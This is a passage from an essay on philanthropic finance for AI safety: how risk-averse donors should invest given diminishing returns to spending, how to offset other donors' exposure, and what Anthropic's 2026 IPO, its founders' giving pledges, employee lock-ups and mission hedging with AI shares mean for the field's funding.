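| 0.375 | 680% | 15% |
| 1 | 255% | 39% |
| 4.25 | 60% | none |

A donor with $1 million would have to borrow $5.8 million to hold 680% of her wealth in stocks. The formula assumes that she can trade continuously and will sell as prices fall. Even the investor with η = 1 would lose about 97% of her money if she couldn't sell during a 38% fall, the size of the 2008–2009 crash in Tomasik's figures.

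The formula also fits ordinary investors badly. Under the same model, people's saving rates imply an η of about 1.1, which would justify putting roughly 230% of their wealth in stocks. They hold about 60%, as if η were 4.25. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. One response is that most people invest too cautiously, which is close to what Christiano thought, and that altruists should make up for it.

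Trammell thought it more likely that the model leaves out good reasons for caution. It has stock prices move in small random steps, but real prices sometimes collapse suddenly. It also omits the disruption caused by spending cuts. A charity that loses a grant may have to move offices and lay off staff, who may then spend months finding other useful work, so a donor has reason to keep her grants steady.

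Another reason is that someone who expects useful inventions will save to buy them, but may care much more about affording one of each than ten. Trammell calculated that if the range of things worth buying grows by only about 0.5% a year, an η of 4.25 is consistent with both how much people save and how cautiously they invest. He suggested that donors may be in the same position, because a little money greatly helps new projects.

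Favaloro shared Trammell's scepticism about using simple models to justify borrowing, and his respect for long-standing investment practice. He said he didn't trust such models as a guide to how much risk Open Philanthropy should take. The two men's practical advice was therefore much closer than the figures of 680% and 60%.

### Offsetting other donors' risks

Trammell agreed with Shulman that a small donor should be unusually willing to start a company. He added that if some donors do this, the others should invest more cautiously than they otherwise would. Start-ups, especially in technology, tend to rise and fall with the stock market but more sharply, so founders add systematic risk to the funding pool as well as idiosyncratic risk.

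In his example, the best mix for the pool would be 60% stocks and 40% bonds if nobody had a start-up. If start-ups carry twice as much systematic risk as stocks, a pool with 30% in start-ups and 70% in bonds has the same systematic risk as that mix. The pool should hold somewhat more than 30% in start-ups, because founders also earn a premium for bearing idiosyncratic risk, but everyone without a start-up should hold only bonds. Christiano had also argued for correcting the pool's overall mix, but he recommended taking more risk because he assumed that the other donors were too cautious.

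Trammell pointed to 2022, when cryptocurrencies fell sharply, as did Meta and Asana, the sources of Moskovitz's fortune. Trammell argued that an endowment in safe bonds would have kept its value and done a lot more good after the crash. A commenter replied that the US Treasury bond market as a whole lost about 13% that year, so the endowment would have needed cash or very short-dated bonds. This objection weakens Trammell's example more than the general argument for holding safe assets.

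When a cause's funding depends on only a few companies, the risks specific to each company don't cancel out. Trammell thought that small donors in this position should look for investments that do well when those companies do badly. But in AI safety, small donors can't offset much of the risk. If everyone except the largest funder holds a tenth of the pool, moving all of that tenth from stocks to bonds lowers the pool's exposure to stocks by only ten percentage points. The largest funder's investments matter far more.

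He also discussed people who haven't started giving yet. Financial advisers sometimes tell young workers to put all their savings in stocks, or even to borrow to buy more, because their future wages are like a large and fairly safe bond. Dickens had applied this argument to philanthropy, with future donations in place of wages. Trammell answered that future donations are a risky asset. Causes go in and out of fashion, people give less in a slump, and many new effective altruist donors are founders of technology companies.

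Suppose a cause's funders have $1 billion in the bank, expect future gifts with a present value of $3 billion, and want 60% of the combined $4 billion to behave like stocks.

| Future gifts behave like | Stocks to buy with the $1 billion in the bank |
|---|---|
| Bonds | $2.4 billion, borrowing $1.4 billion |
| An even mix of stocks and bonds | $0.9 billion |
| Stocks | none, and the total exposure is still too high |

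The same commenter objected that if effective altruism turns out to be a fad, it was probably a bad idea, and people should wish they had funded it less. If so, the money runs out mostly when it matters less. But donors can also lose interest or lose their fortunes while the problem is as serious as ever, and a reserve of safe assets is then very valuable.

### Curvature in AI safety

In 2023 Trammell knew of no good public estimate of η for AI safety. Staff at Open Philanthropy were working on estimates for causes other than global health, but much of that work was preliminary and they didn't want to publish their conclusions. The organisation had given one hint in 2021, when it said it expected returns to research and advocacy, which depend heavily on people, to diminish roughly logarithmically and so faster than returns to GiveWell's programmes. AI safety consists mostly of research and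 advocacy, but the logarithmic rate was a prior expectation, not a measurement.

Trammell offered a simple model of spending to reduce existential risk. Money buys safeguards, a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail, and each is equally likely to fail, independently of the rest. Every billion dollars then removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If that proportion is a half,

chance of catastrophe = b × 2^(−x)

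where b is the risk with no spending and x is total spending in billions of dollars. The value of the next dollar also halves with each billion, which makes η equal to x times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69x.

| Total spending | Share of the original risk that remains | Curvature (η) | Share in stocks by Merton's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.69 | 370% |
| $2 billion | 25% | 1.4 | 180% |
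| $5 billion | 3% | 3.5 | 74% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Merton's formula assumes a constant η. The original risk b doesn't affect η, but the power of money affects it a lot. If it takes $10 billion to halve the risk, η is only 0.07 at $1 billion of spending and 0.35 at $5 billion. So on this model, if the money spent so far has barely reduced the risk, returns are still close to linear.

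That conclusion is premature because the model treats all safeguards as equally good. Funders usually pay for the best projects first, so returns can fall steeply even while almost all of the risk remains. If the quality of projects declines in the way Open Philanthropy expected for research, η is about 1 no matter how little the money has achieved so far.

Demaree thought returns in AI safety diminish very steeply, and claimed that the second $100 million of research buys much less than the first. This is plausible, but it does little to narrow down η. On a curve with constant η, the second $100 million does 54% as much good as the first if η is 0.38 and 7% as much if η is 0.9, and many people would call either "much less". The claim conflicts with the halving model, in which the second $100 million does 93% as much good as the first.

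Other people expect returns to diminish more slowly because researchers in a young field keep finding new things to work on. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that AI safety may be too undeveloped to have had many easy early gains. If a funder can spread money over more areas at once, Favaloro's flattening effect applies. But new areas don't always justify more risk. If each new area needs a small amount of money early on and much less after that, Trammell's argument about new things to buy applies, and the funder should make sure she has some money whenever an area opens.

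The figures published since then are still judgements, and none comes from fitting a curve to grant data. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person at the value US policymakers place on a life. In most scenarios Jones modelled, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk. For the United States that is around $300 billion, hundreds of times what the largest AI safety funders gave in 2025. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. His result suggests that the next dollar would still be worth spending even if total spending were far larger. Like Bankman-Fried's $100 billion figure, though, it is weak evidence about how fast returns diminish.

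Two informal judgements about the field's current work imply very different values of η. An EA Forum commenter guessed that doubling the number of people working to prevent loss of control of AI, by adding about 400 similar people, would add about as much value as the existing work produces, or half as much after allowing for diminishing returns. The second figure implies an η of about 0.4. Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for longtermist philanthropy, values a year of the AI safety nonprofit field at about 50 billion times the value of a marginal dollar. If the field costs $1 billion a year, its average dollar does 50 times as much good as a marginal dollar. That implies an η of about 0.98 if η is constant, and more than 5 under the halving model.

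Much of the gap probably comes from their different assumptions about newcomers. The commenter imagined 400 who were as good as the existing staff, whereas Stein-Perlman thinks newcomers tend to add much less than average. On his figures, a researcher responsible for one five-thousandth of the field's value is worth $10 million a year. If good researchers are that scarce, it is hard to buy more of the field's best work with extra money.

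Returns might diminish more slowly if money could buy research from AI systems. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong values the next $1 million for AI safety nonprofits at about 1.5 millionths of the value of preventing an AI takeover. It values the next $1 million for computing power, much of it to run AI systems on safety work, at about 0.4 millionths, even after tens of billions of dollars have been spent. The post estimates that the nonprofits need only about $7 billion in total, in today's money. If the lower value holds when total spending reaches $50 billion, η is about 0.7 between $7 billion and $50 billion. The post describes the computing figure as very unstable, and is uncertain whether funders will be able to turn money into computing power, or use it well, when the time comes.

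## AI company shares as a source of AI safety money, 2025–2026

In October 2025, most philanthropic money for AI safety still came from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), which advises their foundation, Good Ventures, wrote that the two organisations accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's funding, and asked other donors to join. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the money, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. A year later, the field expects much larger sums from the founders and staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and most of that money is in Anthropic shares.

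Coefficient Giving thought that the grants it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Good Ventures turns down some good potential grantees, such as certain conservative policy groups. Groups working on European policy benefit from having European funders. Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore can't fully replace money that independent donors lose, so those donors should be more careful than the size of the whole funding pool suggests.

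### The flotation and the pledges

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledged shares are worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. If a tenth of the pledged money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $1.1 billion a year, almost three times what Coefficient Giving gave it in 2025.

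Anthropic's stock market filing described the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

The value of the pledge also changes quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). They fell below the offering price on 24 November, as described by Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. By 3 December they had reached $122.14, a price given in ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). The founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the flotation. If they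 have sold none, the pledge has been worth:

| Date | Share price | 80% of the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| October, at the last private price | $59 | $79 billion |
| 18 November, offering price | $83 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 | $151 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $119 billion |
| 24 November, during trading | below $83 | below $112 billion |
| 3 December, during trading | $122.14 | $165 billion |

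The rise of more than $50 billion between 24 November and 3 December is over 100 times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That is 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offering price, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. AI safety nonprofits may receive little of this money. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help with AI's effects on jobs, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

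Some of the field's older money also depends on AI companies. Pollard reports that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and that, according to a spokesperson, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of it.

AI-related shares fell sharply twice in 2026. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in July. Between 6 October and 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 47.5% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 11.6% (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 20 November alone, the S&P 500 fell by 3.7% and Anthropic by 9.1% (Troise and Veiga 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). Anthropic's quick recovery suggests that its share price doesn't simply follow the rest of the industry, but two weeks of trading is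 little evidence of how closely they are linked.

### Shares that donors can't sell and shares they choose to keep

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. These restrictions, called lock-ups, are common after a company goes public because a rush of sales could push down the share price. A donor under a lock-up may be unable to diversify when she wants to, but she can control how much she promises to charities before she can sell.

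The lock-ups don't cover every share, though. MarketWatch found in the prospectus that directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth $26 billion at the offering price. Shareholders can sell up to 303 million more from 15 December, with further releases in January and February and a much larger release after the company publishes its annual results. After each release, more of employees' concentration in Anthropic stock is by choice, because keeping shares they could sell is the same decision as buying them with cash.

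Staff had already faced that choice in April 2026, when Anthropic let them sell some of their shares. Buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted because employees preferred to keep them. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February and later valued it at $965 billion, so the employees who kept their shares gained a lot, and the causes they support may benefit too.

That is one outcome, from a company people discuss largely because it succeeded. Employees who kept their shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that floated about six months earlier, did worse because the price had fallen sharply by November, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. The finance scholar Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American shares going back to 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. The most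 common result was a total loss, and 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain.

### Taking risks with grants instead

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, used Bessembinder's figures in 2026 to argue that many donors take too much risk with their wealth, by keeping it in a single company's shares, and too little with their grants, by giving only to charities with the strongest evidence. He recommended that they diversify their wealth, spread their grants more widely and accept more risk within those grants. As a starting point, he suggested putting 70% of donations into well-evidenced work, 20–30% into funds that back riskier projects, and up to 10% into long shots that donors choose themselves.

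Lewars used venture capital as a rough guide to how often risky grants succeed. About two thirds of venture investments return less than the investor put in, and about 4% return more than ten times as much. If 4% of grants are hits on that scale, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of getting none (0.96 to the fifth power). She would need 17 grants for an even chance of at least one hit and 57 for a 90% chance. Few individuals can assess that many projects, so Lewars advised giving through funds that can. He runs such a fund for global health and told readers to discount his advice for that reason.

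His case builds on "hits-based giving", which Open Philanthropy set out in 2016. Under this approach, a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail, because a few very large successes can do enough good to justify the rest. Open Philanthropy argued that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal has probably been funded already, so a funder who insists on all three will miss many of the best opportunities.

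A funder can consistently accept failed grants and still refuse to stake its endowment on one share. A successful grant does good, while a successful investment produces money, which has diminishing returns. A fund that makes 100 grants, each with a 4% chance of success, expects four successes and has only a 1.7% chance of none, provided the grants succeed or fail independently. Even if they all fail, it can make more grants the next year from the rest of its endowment, whereas a fund that loses everything on one share cannot.

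A commenter agreed that it makes no sense to combine very risky investments with very cautious donations, but asked why anyone should keep a core of low-risk donations instead of giving everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value, or to the few that might have it. Lewars replied that those choices were defensible, but that he didn't want to recommend something so extreme without knowing the donor and would still back a range of projects.

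The commenter has the better argument if the donor is morally risk-neutral. Her 82% chance of no hit doesn't matter in itself, because the cause benefits from other donors' hits as well as hers. Spreading her grants makes at least one success more likely, but doesn't raise the expected number of successes per dollar. Lewars had a more practical reason for spreading them. In his experience, most donors who took large risks with their grants would quit after a year. A donor who can keep giving through a run of failures doesn't need that protection.

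Lewars's advice about wealth holds up better. He granted that selling would mean less money for charity if the shares kept rising. But he thought a donor who gives once and can't give again often does more harm than by giving nothing, and he recommended that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years.

### The case for holding AI shares as a hedge

Some donors have a reason to own AI shares even if they don't expect a higher return, because the shares may be worth the most when safety work is most urgent. If AI companies do unusually well, it may be because AI is advancing quickly, which may leave less time to make it safe. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the general argument for this strategy, called mission hedging, in a 2019 paper on foundations that invest in companies whose activities they oppose. A foundation that fights climate change, for instance, could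 own oil shares so that it has more to spend if oil companies prosper and emissions rise. Later writers applied the idea to AI companies and chipmakers.

The strategy can make sense even if the shares earn no more than other shares of similar risk. Buying them from another investor gives the company no new money, though heavy buying could push up the price and make it easier for the company to raise money.

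But mission hedging works best when few other donors are doing it. In the earlier example, the pool is $20 billion in a boom and $2 billion in a crash. Suppose the small donor bets on AI shares, which pay 2.2 times the stake in a boom and nothing in a crash. The bet is worthwhile only if the boom makes safety work more valuable by enough to outweigh the extra money everyone else will have. The table gives the break-even point, measured by how much good a dollar would have to do in the boom compared with the crash if total spending were the same in both.

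| Curvature (η) | Break-even value of a dollar in the boom, relative to the crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 times |
| 0.38 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 8.3 times |
| 2 | 83 times |

If the pool didn't depend on AI shares, the figure would be 0.83 at every curvature, and even a slightly greater need for money in the boom would strengthen the case for buying. A donor whose cause is funded from other sources is roughly in this position. AI safety already has a very large mission hedge in the shares held by Anthropic's founders and staff, so with logarithmic returns, another donor should add to it only if she thinks a boom makes safety money more than eight times as useful at the same level of spending.

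A boom in AI shares might not make AI safety money more useful. Investors may bid up AI companies because their systems are reliable and customers trust them, in which case the shares would do best when AI is least dangerous. If people lose control of AI, money may be useless. The shares can also crash without AI becoming safer. Troise and Veiga linked the November sell-off partly to worries that AI companies' share prices and heavy spending were unjustified, and partly to the midterm elections, in which some candidates wanted to slow the building of data centres. Slower construction might reduce the danger, but a loss of investor confidence might not, because the companies can keep improving their models while their shares fall.

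A stake in one company is a particularly poor hedge. If a less careful competitor overtakes Anthropic, the risk from AI could rise while Anthropic's shares fall. An employee who believes in mission hedging could sell some of her shares and buy shares in a broad range of AI companies, including competitors. She would still have more money in an AI boom, but would depend less on Anthropic's success.

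### Whether the market underprices AI

Donors may also hold AI shares because they expect AI to change the economy far more than other investors expect. Those who believed this in early 2026 have so far been right about Anthropic. Anthropic's employees also know the technology well, and some may have good reason to think outsiders underestimate it.

Donors would have to be very optimistic about an AI company to justify holding only its shares. By Merton's formula, holding a single asset makes sense only if its expected return exceeds that of safe bonds by at least η times the square of its volatility. Under logarithmic returns to spending (η = 1), the required excess return is about 2 percentage points a year for a diversified stock portfolio with 14% volatility, and 36 points for a single share with 60% volatility. Even at η = 0.38, the single share would need almost 14 points. These figures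 assume that one donor supplies the whole pool, but they are also a reasonable guide for one of many donors with the same shares.

A donor can be right about AI and still lose money on AI shares. Competition may pass most of the gains to customers, or the profits may go to companies that don't exist yet. She also has to think the shares are underpriced, because the current price already reflects other people's optimism. Anthropic has to do far better to reward someone who invests at a valuation of almost $2.2 trillion than someone who invested at $380 billion.

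### Giving before the new money arrives

A donor who expects others to give much more to her cause soon has a reason to give earlier. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2025) wrote that he usually gave half his income but was considering giving some of his savings too. He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he had $200,000 to give, he could give it all this year or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year.

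Kaufman could also invest that $100,000 and give it next year. To do as much good as it would now, it would have to grow to about $910,000 under logarithmic returns, or about $230,000 at η = 0.38. Ordinary investments almost never grow by even the smaller amount in a year. Anthropic shares may have, since the company's value rose from $380 billion in February to almost $2.2 trillion in December, though part of that rise came from issuing new shares. For someone who already held them, waiting could have been better at η = 0.38.

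Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that it might take a long time to go public, or that its employees might prefer other causes. But giving early can be the better choice even if the windfall is unlikely. If the windfall never came and the charity got $1 million from other donors in each year, splitting the $200,000 across the two years would be slightly better than giving it all now. Under logarithmic returns, giving it all now is still the better bet if the windfall has more than about a 10% chance of arriving.

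That calculation leaves out what the charity does with the money. Kaufman favoured grants that help organisations prepare to use larger sums, because programmes take time to grow. Organisations that hire staff for a windfall that never comes may have to dismiss them. Commenters on the EA Forum compared the situation to FTX, recalling people who had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations shortly before FTX's money disappeared. An early donor can reduce this risk by funding things that remain useful on a small budget, such as training people to assess grants.

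More grant assessors would be useful in any case. A Coefficient Giving employee guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assess AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and it judged that its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that judgement is right, part of what looks like diminishing returns is due to a shortage of people who can find good projects, and spending money now to train more of them would increase the impact of the billions that come later.

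Kaufman's window was still open in December 2026. The IPO came about seven months earlier than the median forecast he had cited, but most of the staff's money is still locked up.

### Donors with a stake in the companies they fund others to watch

Some of the organisations that might receive this money test AI companies' models or argue for laws to restrain the companies. One writer on the EA Forum compared this funding to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but an institute that depends on the company will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work. This can happen without any donor demanding anything. If Anthropic's employees share a view of what makes AI safe, groups that agree with them will grow faster than groups that want Anthropic to stop.

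The writer acknowledged that thousands of employees won't all think alike, and that governments and other foundations are also starting to pay for AI safety. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Most of the shares are still locked up, so it is too early to check either prediction.

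Even if the money doesn't change anyone's conclusions, it may make those conclusions less persuasive. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence. The Trump White House has since sharply criticized effective altruism, according to Olson, and a former White House official has attacked Anthropic's chief executive over an old blog post about charity. A group that uses Anthropic money to argue for AI regulation could be accused of serving Anthropic's interests, whatever it recommends.

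Selling the shares would remove part of the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from it, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the money it can give away still depends on how well Anthropic does. A donor who sells and holds other assets no longer has a financial interest in the company, though she may still have friends there and share its outlook.
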